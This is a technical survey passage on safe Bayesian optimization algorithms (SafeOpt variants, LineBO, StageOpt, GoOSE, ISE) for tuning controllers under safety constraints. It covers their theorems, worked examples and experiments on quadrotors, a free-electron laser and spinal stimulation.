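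*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. It assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a model that the user can sample. Each function in the model combines fixed building blocks with random weights. The algorithm draws many functions, adjusts each to fit the measurements, and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as the confidence limits. The building blocks may contain jumps, so the model can include functions that have no Lipschitz constant.

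In one example, covering 1,000 settings at the chosen confidence level took 21,338 sampled functions, only 41 of which touched the upper or lower limit anywhere. A refined method uses the number of functions that touch a limit to decide how many samples it needs. It drew 1,877 functions in total and produced valid limits from a final batch of 674.

The resulting guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's. It applies to each trial separately, with 90 percent probability in the experiments, and only if the sampling model is right. If violations were independent and each trial carried the full 10 percent risk that the theorem allows, only 12 percent of 20-trial runs would be free of violations. The algorithm completed 20 trials on a real Furuta pendulum without a violation, but one run is not enough to estimate how often others would fail.

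## How does the method handle several constraints and many parameters?

The 2015 version of SafeOpt uses a single function for both performance and safety, so a setting counts as safe if it performs above a minimum. This test is wrong for many machines, because the settings that score best also strain the hardware most. Berkenkamp and colleagues had this problem when they tuned a second, nonlinear controller on their quadrotor. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the vehicle corrects an error, and a damping ratio. They scored each flight by its root-mean-square distance from the target during a one-metre change of position, and at first set a safety limit only on this score. The algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the seed. Controllers this aggressive amplify measurement noise, and the experimenters stopped the run after a serious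 crash.

The safety guarantee covers only the quantities the user declares as constraints, and this run had no constraint on oscillation. A quadrotor that oscillates around its target turns quickly, so the experimenters added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity. The manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4 radians per second, so the margin was typically less than 0.1. With the second constraint, the search stopped short of the dangerous settings and moved to higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly smaller time constants and better tracking. In another test, the quadrotor flew a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second, with limits on both tracking error and angular velocity, and every flight stayed within both limits.

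### One model for all the functions

The extended algorithm is called SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints". It has one performance function $f$ and $q$ safety functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, shifted so that every threshold is 0. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine them into a single function with an index as an extra input:

$$s(x,i) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } i = 0,\\ g_i(x) & \text{if } i = 1,\dots,q.\end{cases}$$

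Each trial gives $q+1$ measurements, one for each value of $i$. Because $s$ is a single function, one GP can model it and most of the 2015 proof still applies. The kernel can include a term for similarities between the functions. If vibration and tracking error tend to rise together, measuring one then narrows the interval for the other. Without such a term, the model is equivalent to a separate GP for each function.

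A setting has to satisfy every constraint, so the safe set becomes an intersection:

$$S_t = \bigcap_{i=1}^{q}\ \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{\, x' \in D \ :\ \ell_t^{\,i}(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \,\big\},$$

where $\ell_t^{\,i}(x)$ is the lower limit for constraint $i$. Different certified settings may cover different constraints. Suppose gains 2 and 4 are certified, $L = 1$, and the constraints are margins for motor current and vibration. At gain 2 the lower limits are 1.3 for current and 0.5 for vibration, and at gain 4 they are 0.4 and 1.2. Gain 3 is one unit from each. Gain 2 guarantees it a current margin of 0.3, gain 4 guarantees it a vibration margin of 0.2, and together they certify it, though neither could do so alone.

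The maximizers depend only on $f$. A setting is an expander if its upper limit for at least one constraint would be high enough to show that an uncertified setting meets that constraint, since other certified settings may show that it meets the rest. This definition can waste trials. If motor current limits the search and vibration is never a problem, settings at the edge of the safe set still count as expanders because their vibration margins are large, even though no trial there can extend the set.

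The algorithm then tries the expander or maximizer with the widest interval for any of the functions. When the functions have different units, one with large numerical values could dominate this choice, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties.

The theorem keeps its form, except that its safety guarantee covers all the constraints together. The information gain now counts $q+1$ measurements per round, so $\gamma_{(q+1)t}$ replaces $\gamma_t$ in the condition for $t^*$, and the confidence scaling is

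$$\beta_t = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_{(q+1)(t-1)} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The bound $B$ applies to the norm of the combined function. If the kernel treats the functions as independent, their squared norms add up. An objective and 224 constraints, as in the accelerator study mentioned at the beginning, could then have a combined norm of 30 even if each function has a norm of 2. A user can avoid this by applying the confidence bound to each function separately, with a failure probability of $\delta/(q+1)$. The norm bound then stays at 2, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the logarithm in the formula rises from 3.0 to 8.4.

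### Certification without a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the version without a Lipschitz constant that later became popular in robotics. The kernel already describes how quickly the function can change, and a separate constant is one more number to guess. In the version for several constraints, the safe set is

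$$S_t = S_0 \cup \big\{\, x \in D \ :\ \ell_t^{\,i}(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i = 1,\dots,q \,\big\}.$$

The algorithm computes the lower limits from the current GP alone, without intersecting its confidence intervals with those from earlier rounds. The safe set can therefore shrink after a bad measurement, which lets the algorithm correct a limit that was too high. Only the seeds are guaranteed to stay in the set.

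Expanders need a new definition because the old one used $L$ to work out which settings a good measurement would certify as safe. For each candidate, the algorithm temporarily adds a noise-free artificial observation to the GP, equal to the candidate's upper limit. If the updated GP would certify at least one new setting as safe, the candidate is an expander.

In the one-gain example from the beginning, a trial at gain 1 gave a score of 1.5. With $\beta = 2$, the lower limit was 0.12 at gain 1.5 and −0.80 at gain 2, so gains 1 and 1.5 are safe on a grid with steps of 0.5. To test gain 1.5, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement there equal to its upper limit, 2.28. This raises the lower limit at gain 2 to 1.57, so gain 1.5 is an expander. The same test at gain 1, where the upper limit is 1.97, raises the lower limit at gain 2 only to −0.40, so gain 1 is not an expander.

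Testing every candidate this way is slow, because each test needs a new GP calculation. The implementation saves time by first finding the widest interval among the maximizers. Only candidates with wider intervals could be chosen instead, so it tests those in descending order of width and stops at the first expander. It usually tests few candidates or none.

This version keeps the safety guarantee if the multiplier $\beta_t$ is valid, but full exploration is hard to prove. The method classifies a neighbouring setting as safe only when the GP's confidence interval there clears the safety threshold. That interval depends on all the trials so far and on $\beta_t$, which may grow. An accurate estimate at one setting therefore no longer certifies a definite region around it as safe.

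Safety now depends entirely on the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore set its length scales before the first trial and keep them fixed, because fitting a kernel to data that the algorithm selected can produce confidence intervals that miss the true function. In the 30-flight quadrotor test described earlier, they used a length scale of 0.05 for each of the two gains, in a search range 0.7 wide. The grid had 10,000 settings and included gains that would certainly cause a crash. The seed was (−0.4, −0.4), a stable but poor controller. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where uncertainty was greatest and the controller was unstable.

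### Why grids fail beyond about three parameters

A grid with 50 values per parameter has 2,500 settings for two parameters, 125,000 for three, 6.25 million for four and almost $10^{17}$ for ten. SafeOpt needs an interval at every setting in every round. With three parameters and half the grid certified, its search for expanders has to compare 3.9 billion pairs of settings.

A coarser grid doesn't solve this, because its points may be too far apart for the search to expand. If the seed's lower limit is 0.2 above the threshold and $L = 1$, the method can certify only settings within 0.2 of the seed. A grid with a spacing of 0.5 has no other points that close, so the search never leaves the seed. Randomly chosen settings have the same problem when there are many parameters. The root-mean-square distance between two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 is 0.58 with two parameters and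 12.9 with 1,000. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeOpt failed to expand from the initial points on artificial functions with 1,000 inputs.

### Replacing the grid with an optimizer

The certification test needs only the GP's interval at the setting in question, so an optimizer can search a continuous space for the next trial and compute intervals only where it needs them. In 2017 Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues did this with particle swarms. A particle swarm is a group of candidate points that move through the search space, each drawn towards the best positions that it and the others have found. The swarm moves only within the model, and the machine runs only the setting finally chosen. Swarms are heuristic, however, and Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient safe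 learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* that swarms need adjustment to perform well.

Zagorowska and colleagues keep SafeOpt's definitions and rewrite the choice of the next trial as two optimization problems. One looks for the maximizer with the widest interval, with the safety limits and the maximizer condition as constraints. The other looks for an expander, and it searches over pairs: a certified setting $x$ and an uncertified setting $x'$ that a good result at $x$ would certify. Since such a pair may not exist, the second problem uses a penalty instead of a strict condition:

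$$\max_{x,\,x'} \ \Big[\max_i w_t(x,i) \;-\; \rho\,\max\big\{0,\ -\min_{j}\, \tilde\ell_t^{\,j}(x')\big\}\Big].$$

Here $\tilde\ell_t^{\,j}(x')$ is the lower limit at $x'$ after the artificial observation at $x$, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the penalty at the solution is above zero, $x$ is not an expander and the algorithm tries the maximizer instead. The machine never runs $x'$, so a solver that misses the best pair leads to a less informative trial, which still has to pass the safety test.

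The method may still explore less if the solver misses the best pair. The solver searches locally, so the method draws random points, sorts them into certified and uncertified ones, and starts the solver from a certified point paired with its nearest uncertified neighbour. In a simulation with three gains and evenly spread starting points, the final safe set covered 31 percent of the search space with 100 points and 0.3 percent with 700. With more points, the two points in each pair were closer together, so the solver stayed near the seeds. The recommended controller was the same in both cases. But in one run with 300 purely random points, the search stopped after two rounds and returned one of the seeds.

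The method also tuned four gains of an industrial positioning stage, with limits on the position error and on vibration in the velocity signal. The table compares the method with SafeOpt on a grid, the manufacturer's automatic tuner, and GoOSE, another safe search algorithm, which uses expanders less. The errors are averages over ten positions, in the paper's scaled units.

| Method | Rounds | Running time | Position error |
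|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50 | 253 min | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 100 | 37 min | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 min | 31.7 |
| Manufacturer's tuner | | 2 min | 52.6 |

The experimenters stopped the grid version halfway, when a single round was taking 20 minutes. Its large error is due to both the early stop and the coarse grid, which had no settings near the best one. The expander search took most of the computing time in both versions of SafeOpt.

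### LineBO: one line at a time

With dozens of parameters, even an optimizer struggles to search the whole space in every round. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoid the problem by never searching more than one dimension at a time. Their algorithm, LineBO, starts at a point $\hat x_0$. In step $i$ it chooses a direction $v_i$ and considers only the settings on the line

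$$\mathcal{L}_i = \{\, \hat x_{i-1} + a\,v_i \ :\ a \in \mathbb{R} \,\} \cap D.$$

The method runs Bayesian optimization on one line through the parameter space at a time, until it has found the best setting on that line to within $\epsilon$. That setting becomes $\hat x_i$, and the next line passes through it. A fine grid on a line needs no more points with 40 parameters than with 2. All the lines share one GP over the full space, so measurements from earlier lines still improve predictions on later ones.

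SafeLineBO, the safe version, runs SafeOpt on each line. The certified settings form an interval around the current best point, and only its two ends can be expanders, which removes the part of SafeOpt that takes the most computation. The operator can also plot the GP along the current line next to the measurements to check whether the model fits, since a badly chosen kernel may cause violations.

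Kirschner and colleagues tried three ways of choosing directions. Their theory is based on random directions. Changing one parameter at a time worked well on many benchmarks. The third, DescentLineBO, estimates the direction of steepest improvement by taking small trial steps from the current best point, each along the gradient of a function drawn from the GP. In the benchmarks it took two trial steps per parameter, so a 40-parameter problem would need 80 before each line search. The published pseudocode does not check that these steps are safe. They do not lie on the line that SafeOpt searches, so a safe version has to check them separately.

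### How fast LineBO converges

The first of two convergence results concerns the whole search space. It depends on the effective dimension $d_e$, the number of independent directions in which the function actually varies. A machine may have 40 adjustable parameters of which many combinations have no effect on the outcome. With random directions, after $K$ lines,

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x_K) \ \le\ O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\ln\tfrac1\delta\Big)^{2/(d_e-1)} + \epsilon\right)$$

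with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof considers how likely a random line is to hit the region around the optimum where the shortfall is at most $\tau$. Near a smooth peak this region has a radius proportional to $\sqrt\tau$, and a random line hits it with a probability of order $\tau^{(d_e-1)/2}$. The directions without effect do not matter, because the region extends all the way along them. LineBO does not need to know $d_e$, whereas some competing methods do.

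The exponent makes this rate very slow when many directions matter. Halving the first term takes twice as many lines if $d_e = 3$, about 23 times as many if $d_e = 10$, and about 740,000 times as many if $d_e = 40$. Kirschner and colleagues attribute this result to random exploration and say it is the best one can hope for in the worst case.

The second result applies near a peak. Suppose the function curves downwards in every direction, with curvature between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, and the search stays in this area. Then the expected shortfall from the peak satisfies

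$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*) - f(\hat x_K)\big] \le \frac{c_{\max}\,d}{c_{\min}}\,\epsilon + \Big(1 - \frac{c_{\min}}{c_{\max}\,d}\Big)^{K}\big(f(x^*) - f(\hat x_0)\big).$$

A random direction captures on average $1/d$ of the squared gradient, so each line removes a fixed fraction of the shortfall on average. If the peak is equally curved in all directions and $d = 40$, that fraction is at least 2.5 percent, and 28 lines are enough to halve the shortfall, apart from the $\epsilon$ term. The number of lines needed grows only in proportion to $d$, though $d$ counts every parameter, including those without effect. For the squared exponential kernel, the expected shortfall after $T$ trials is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\ln T/T}$.

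Both rates are for LineBO without safety constraints, and the paper proves no convergence rate for the safe version, SafeLineBO. The proofs assume that the algorithm can find the best setting anywhere on each line, but SafeOpt can reach only the part of the line that it can certify step by step from the current point. If a random line passes through the optimum but an unsafe gap lies between the optimum and the current point, SafeLineBO can't reach the optimum along that line. Each line search does have SafeOpt's safety guarantee, under the same assumptions.

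The SafeLineBO paper discusses when the method can be expected to succeed. If the safe region is convex, a straight safe path leads from any safe setting to the optimum. The method can also succeed if all settings better than the seed are safe and form a convex region, because the search then never has to leave that region. It can fail on a U-shaped safe region, even with two parameters. Suppose the seed is at the top of one arm, the optimum is at the top of the other, and performance is poor around the bend. SafeOpt on a two-dimensional grid can work its way around the bend, but SafeLineBO moves only to better points, and the straight line across the gap is unsafe.

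On benchmarks with 2, 6 and 10 parameters, the safe versions of LineBO had clearly lower regret than SafeOpt's particle-swarm version, and than SafeOpt itself where it could run. The constraint in these tests was a threshold on the objective, so every setting better than the seed was safe. That favours a method that only moves to better points, and the result may not hold for machines with a separate safety constraint. Performance also depended strongly on the starting point.

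### Tuning a free-electron laser

Kirschner and colleagues developed LineBO for SwissFEL, a free-electron laser that accelerates electrons to produce short, bright X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune it to maximize the pulse energy, which takes time away from experiments. The machine fires 25 times a second and each measurement averages ten consecutive readings, so a measurement takes 0.4 seconds. This speed rules out methods that need long computations between trials. Machine experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters for the tests, including magnet currents and beam positions.

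The researchers first compared DescentLineBO with Nelder–Mead, a standard search method at accelerators, without safety constraints. They detuned the machine and ran each method twice from the same starting point. DescentLineBO improved faster and reached a higher pulse energy. They then compared LineBO with SafeLineBO, with a minimum pulse energy as the constraint. SafeLineBO kept to the limit and converged faster than LineBO because its search space was smaller. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the experts' previous setting, which they had found with help from a random-walk optimizer.

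The evidence for safety with 40 parameters is limited. The paper shows only one successful run, which the caption attributes to LineBO, whereas the conclusion describes the 40-parameter tuning as an application of SafeLineBO. Violating the constraint would also have had fairly mild consequences, since low pulse energy disrupts the users' experiments but does not damage the machine. Electron losses are the more serious hazard, but the monitors for them were unavailable for technical reasons. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that the LineBO implementation used a heuristic confidence multiplier, so the formal guarantee did not apply.

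The 2022 accelerator study by Kirschner and colleagues tuned 24 target values for the beam position at SwissFEL, with 16 loss monitors combined into a single constraint. No losses occurred, so this run doesn't show how the algorithm behaves close to the limit. The study also tested a version of LineBO that limits the size of each change. This version performed as well as the unrestricted one and kept the machine much steadier, which matters when tuning takes place during users' experiments.

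### Hundreds of parameters

Other methods first shrink the search space. *Opening the Black Box* describes SafeOpt-HD, which runs a genetic search on a simulator that takes little compute but may be inaccurate, to find the relevant part of the space, and then confines the search to that part. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) also target larger problems in *GoSafeOpt*, whose algorithm for dynamical systems can reach separate safe regions.

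HdSafeBO, by Wei and colleagues, handles the most parameters, from a few hundred to several thousand. It maps the settings into a space with fewer dimensions while preserving the distances between them, exactly or approximately. It then searches a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box doubles in width after a series of safe improvements and halves after a series of failures, which include unsafe trials.

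HdSafeBO handles many parameters, but its definition of safety is much weaker than SafeOpt's. It admits a setting if the *upper* limit for the safety function is above the threshold, whereas SafeOpt requires the lower limit to be above it. In the GP model, the safety function is at or above the upper limit $\mu + \beta\sigma$ with probability $1 - \Phi(\beta)$, so every admitted setting is safe with at least that probability. This guaranteed minimum is 16 percent for $\beta = 1$ and below 50 percent for any positive $\beta$. A user who requires 90 percent needs $\beta = -1.28$, which makes $\mu + \beta\sigma$ a lower limit again. The probability applies to each trial separately, and a second theorem bounds the expected total size of the violations. Wei and colleagues argue that the optimistic rule is practical because in many applications a fair share of the settings tried by random search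 are safe.

In the artificial functions with 1,000 inputs, only 40 directions affected the outcome, and the algorithm searched a 50-dimensional space. It found better settings than LineBO and four other methods, with a larger share of safe trials and smaller total violations. It also learned to control 55 simulated hand muscles to rotate and hold a bottle, which every comparison method failed to do. In people, it optimized electrical stimulation that produces movement. The high share of safe trials is an experimental result, well beyond what the optimistic rule guarantees.

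Recent methods that try to keep SafeOpt's stricter form of safety have tuned far fewer parameters. The 2025 and 2026 methods described earlier, which estimate the norm or sample whole functions, tuned at most eight, though that is still enough for a typical controller.

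## When should the algorithm expand the safe set, and when should it optimize?

SafeOpt tries the expander or maximizer with the widest interval, so it may spend trials extending the safe set in a direction where its model already rules out good performance. This waste grows with the number of parameters because more of the safe settings lie on the edge of the set. A safe region 25 settings wide in each direction has 2 settings on its edge with one parameter, 96 with two and 3,458 with three. Several later algorithms divide their trials differently between expansion and optimization, but they still try only certified settings, so the choice of rule affects the speed of the search and not its safety.

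### A common example

Seven settings, numbered 0 to 6, lie one unit apart. The safety threshold is 0 and the safety function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The seed is setting 3, which the algorithm has already tried. Its lower safety limit is 1.3, which is enough to certify settings 2 and 4 as safe.

| Setting | Certified | Safety interval | Performance interval | True safety | True performance |
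|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | −1.0 to 3.5 | −0.6 to 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | no | −0.5 to 3.3 | −0.3 to 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | yes | 0.5 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | no | −0.6 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | no | −1.2 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Performance at setting 3 is at least 1.3, and the upper limits at settings 0, 1 and 2 are all lower than that, so the best setting cannot be on the left. For simplicity, each trial measures both functions and changes only the intervals at the setting tried. The new safety interval extends 0.1 to either side of the true value, and the new performance interval extends 0.3.

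SafeOpt's version for several functions starts with setting 2, an expander whose safety interval is 2.1 wide, compared with 1.7 at setting 4. That trial certifies setting 1 as safe, and SafeOpt tries it next because its interval is even wider. The third trial is at setting 4, the fourth at setting 5, which is the best, and the fifth at setting 6. The order also depends on the units. If the performance scores were ten times as large, the performance interval at setting 4 would be 14 wide and SafeOpt would start there.

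### StageOpt: expand first, then optimize

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, split the run into two stages. Their algorithm, StageOpt, certifies settings in the same way as SafeOpt. In the first stage it tries only expanders and looks only at their safety intervals:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t,\; i} \; w_t^{\,i}(x),$$

where $w_t^{\,i}$ is the width of the interval for safety function $i$. The stage ends when

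$$\max_{x \in G_t} w_t^{\,i}(x) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The second stage applies GP-UCB to the performance function inside the safe set.

In the example, StageOpt, like SafeOpt, first tries settings 2, 1, 4 and 5 in that order. Every setting is then certified, so no expanders remain and the second stage begins. StageOpt tries setting 5 again because it has the highest upper performance limit, 2.7 compared with 2.5 at setting 6. SafeOpt instead tries setting 6, which has the wider interval. StageOpt therefore concentrates on good settings sooner.

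Each stage has its own theorem. The first states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and StageOpt certifies the whole $\epsilon$-reachable region within $t^*$ trials. The condition for $t^*$ is the one from SafeOpt's theorem, with the information gain counted over all safety functions, so the bound is just as loose. The second theorem concerns the number of optimization trials $Y$, which is the smallest whole number with

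$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt Y}\Big(B\sqrt{\gamma_Y} + R\sqrt{2\gamma_Y\big(\gamma_Y + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}\Big) \le \zeta.$$

After $Y$ trials, with probability at least $1-\delta$, StageOpt has tried a setting within $\zeta$ of the best one in the region. The proof bounds the average regret of these trials by $\zeta$, so at least one of them was that good. The proof does not identify which one, and with noisy measurements the user may not be able to tell. With $B = 1$, $R = \zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $Y$ would be about 5,500 even if $\gamma_Y$ were only 1, and $\gamma_Y$ would be higher than that for so many trials.

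Sui and colleagues compared the algorithms on random functions over a grid of 25 × 25 settings. For each type of test, they drew 30 combinations of performance and safety functions and ran each combination from 10 seeds for 100 rounds. They ended StageOpt's first stage when the safe region had not grown for 10 rounds, or after 80 rounds, instead of using the theoretical switching test. StageOpt's safe region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt reached good settings sooner, although the two were close with a single safety function. Constrained expected improvement failed to find the optimum. It was very cautious because Sui and colleagues had limited its risk to 0.1 percent per trial to match the other methods' guarantee for a whole run.

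The design of these tests favours StageOpt because the safety functions had a tenth of the performance function's amplitude. Such a difference delays SafeOpt's expansion unless the functions are rescaled.

### The spinal stimulation trial

StageOpt also tuned spinal cord stimulation for a patient paralyzed in all four limbs. Over 10 weeks, the patient made 564 attempts at gripping, each with a fixed pattern of stimulation from an implant with 32 electrode channels. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. They used a version of StageOpt that replaces performance scores with comparisons between each trial and the one before it, but still needs a numerical measurement of safety.

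The physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and it tried no unsafe pattern. Expansion thus took more than half of the experiment, and a smoothed curve of the patient's results did not rise above the physician's best choice until around 400 trials.

The safety record is encouraging for a run of this length, but the patient's grip may have improved through ten weeks of practice, whatever the stimulation. Sui and colleagues assume in their model that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, which they acknowledge is a limitation. With one patient and no parallel treatment for comparison, the trial cannot separate the effect of recovery from that of better settings.

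### When full expansion pays

Full expansion makes most sense when safety is easier to measure than performance. In a clinical setting, the first stage could consist only of questions about comfort, without any grip tests. Full expansion also helps when the two quantities have no common scale, as with a temperature limit and a gripping force, because StageOpt never compares their intervals. A user who expects to optimize several objectives on the same machine can reuse the certified region for each.

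If every trial measures both performance and safety and the budget is small, fully expanding the safe set before optimizing is hard to justify. The best setting may lie well inside the safe region, and a user with 30 trials may run out before optimization starts. The waste is clearest when performance and safety are the same function, because settings at the edge of the safe region are then close to the threshold and so among the worst permitted. Even then, some expansion is necessary, because a better region may lie beyond a mediocre one.

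### GoOSE: expand only towards a target

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) present GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which uses an ordinary optimizer that does not account for safety to choose a target. GoOSE then tries to certify that the target is safe, and learns only as much about the safety function as this requires.

GoOSE keeps two sets. With the threshold at 0, one pass of each calculation adds the settings

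$$p_t(S) = \{\, x : \ell_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } z \in S \,\},$$

$$o_t^\epsilon(S) = \{\, x : u_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \epsilon \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } z \in S \,\}.$$

Repeating the first calculation until nothing changes gives the pessimistic set, which contains the settings that GoOSE may try. Repeating the second gives the optimistic set, which contains every setting that might still become certifiable if the safety function were as high as its upper limits allow. Repetition speeds up certification because GoOSE can certify a whole chain of settings in one round if the lower limit at each setting certifies the next. With a single pass per round, it would need one round for each link.

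The optimizer proposes a target $x^*$ from the optimistic set. If $x^*$ is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by a priority, such as closeness to the target, and finds the highest-ranked ones that it could certify immediately after a good safety measurement at some certified setting. Among the certified settings where such a measurement would be enough and whose intervals are still wider than $\epsilon$, it tries the most uncertain. GoOSE repeats these steps until it certifies $x^*$ or removes it from the optimistic set. If it removes $x^*$, the optimizer proposes another target.

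In the example, GP-UCB proposes setting 5, which has the highest upper performance limit, 3.2. Only setting 4 could certify it directly, since $2.2 - 1 = 1.2$. GoOSE tries setting 4, and that trial raises setting 4's lower safety limit to 1.5, which certifies setting 5. GoOSE then tries setting 5, the best setting, on its second trial. GP-UCB proposes setting 5 again after that, and GoOSE never tries the settings on the left side.

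The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\delta$ however the priorities are set. It also limits the number of expansion trials to a $t^*$ much like SafeOpt's, so the worst case is full expansion. Apart from those trials, the optimizer makes the same choices as if it had been given a fixed safe region from the start, so it keeps its usual regret bound over that region. GoOSE therefore had a bound on cumulative regret a year before SGP-UCB, but regret is measured only against the best reachable setting, and the regret from the expansion trials must be added.

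Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one parameter and 10 functions of two. GoOSE had the lowest average regret in both tests, and its lead was larger with two parameters, where more settings at the edge of the safe set were irrelevant to finding the optimum. The test suited GoOSE because performance and safety were the same function, so each trial at the edge scored badly, and because average regret counts every such trial as a loss. The difference could be much smaller for a user who cares only about the final setting.

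GoOSE depends on its optimizer to propose sensible targets. Suppose the upper performance limit at setting 0 had been 3.4 because the model was very uncertain about that side. GP-UCB would have proposed setting 0, and GoOSE would have spent its first three trials on settings 2, 1 and 0 before finding that performance at 0 is only 0.3. *Transductive Active Learning* describes this as a realistic problem, because with a uniform prior GP-UCB may propose a setting far from the safe set, and GoOSE may keep measuring until it has estimated every certified setting to within $\epsilon$. An overly optimistic target wastes only one trial in ordinary Bayesian optimization, but it wastes many more when each target needs a chain of trials.

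### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE use the width of the confidence interval at a setting to estimate how much trying it will reveal about other settings. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduces ISE, a method that measures this benefit directly. ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid. Like the version of SafeOpt popular in robotics, it certifies settings as safe using only the GP's lower confidence limit.

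For any setting $z$, the GP gives a probability $p(z) = \Phi(-\mu(z)/\sigma(z))$ that $z$ is unsafe. The entropy

$$H(z) = -p(z)\ln p(z) - \big(1-p(z)\big)\ln\big(1-p(z)\big)$$

measures the remaining doubt. It is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the model is sure either way. The information that a trial at $x$ gives about the safety of $z$ is the expected drop in this entropy,

$$I(x;z) = H_n(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H_{n+1}(z \mid y \text{ at } x)\big],$$

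where the average covers all measurements $y$ that the GP considers possible. This average has no exact formula, so ISE replaces the entropy with the close approximation

$$\hat H(z) = \ln 2\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\pi\ln 2}\,\frac{\mu(z)^2}{\sigma(z)^2}\right),$$

which makes it computable in closed form. The next trial is

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\ \max_{z}\ \hat I(x;z).$$

The setting $z$ can be anywhere, but the machine runs only $x$. A numerical optimizer searches over $x$ and $z$ together, so tuning five parameters requires a search in ten dimensions.

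In the example, suppose each interval extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, and the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring settings and much lower between distant ones. A trial at setting 4 then gives 0.13 units of information about setting 5, while a trial at setting 2 gives 0.11 about setting 1. ISE therefore tries setting 4, even though setting 2 has the wider interval, because the safety of setting 5 is less certain. Under the model, setting 5 has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 7 percent for setting 1. ISE does not take performance into account, so it chooses the better side here only by chance.

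### Adding the search for the optimum

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, add a second measure, taken from an existing method called max-value entropy search. It estimates how much a trial at $x$ would reveal about the best performance $f^*$ in the safe set:

$$\alpha^{\mathrm{MES}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f^*}\!\left[\frac{\theta\,\phi(\theta)}{2\,\Phi(\theta)} - \ln\Phi(\theta)\right], \qquad \theta = \frac{f^* - \mu^f(x)}{\sigma^f(x)}.$$

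The combined algorithm, ISE-BO, tries the certified setting where the larger of the two measures is highest:

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\ \max\big\{\alpha^{\mathrm{ISE}}(x),\ \alpha^{\mathrm{MES}}(x)\big\}, \qquad \alpha^{\mathrm{ISE}}(x) = \max_z \hat I(x;z).$$

Both measures are in units of information, so the rule can compare them without a weight, though Bottero and colleagues note that it works best when performance and safety have similar scales. In the example, with 2.2 as a plausible best value in the safe set, a trial at setting 4 gives about 0.36 units of information about the optimum, more than the 0.13 for safety. ISE-BO therefore also starts with setting 4, but its choice takes performance into account.

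The 2024 paper gives a stronger guarantee for exploration than the 2022 paper. The 2022 theorem shows only that, if the safe set stops growing, ISE eventually reduces the GP's variance to any chosen level everywhere inside it. It does not establish how much of the reachable region the set then covers. The 2024 paper defines a reachable region without a Lipschitz constant. A setting belongs to this region if every GP with valid intervals and an uncertainty of at most $\epsilon$ on the settings already certified would certify it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ISE certifies the whole region after finitely many trials. A second theorem extends the result to a simplified form of ISE-BO, which also learns the value of the best setting in the region to any chosen accuracy. Both 2024 results require a finite list of settings, although the algorithm can run without one, which is its main practical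 advantage.

The number of trials in these bounds is even less realistic than SafeOpt's $t^*$. In the 2022 theorem, if the GP's mean can be as large as 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, reducing the GP's standard deviation to 0.1 throughout the safe set may take more than $10^{22}$ trials. This is because a clearly safe setting has almost no entropy left, so another trial there would give almost no information about safety. The proof can therefore only show that ISE will return to that setting after exhausting all the others.

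### How the information rules performed

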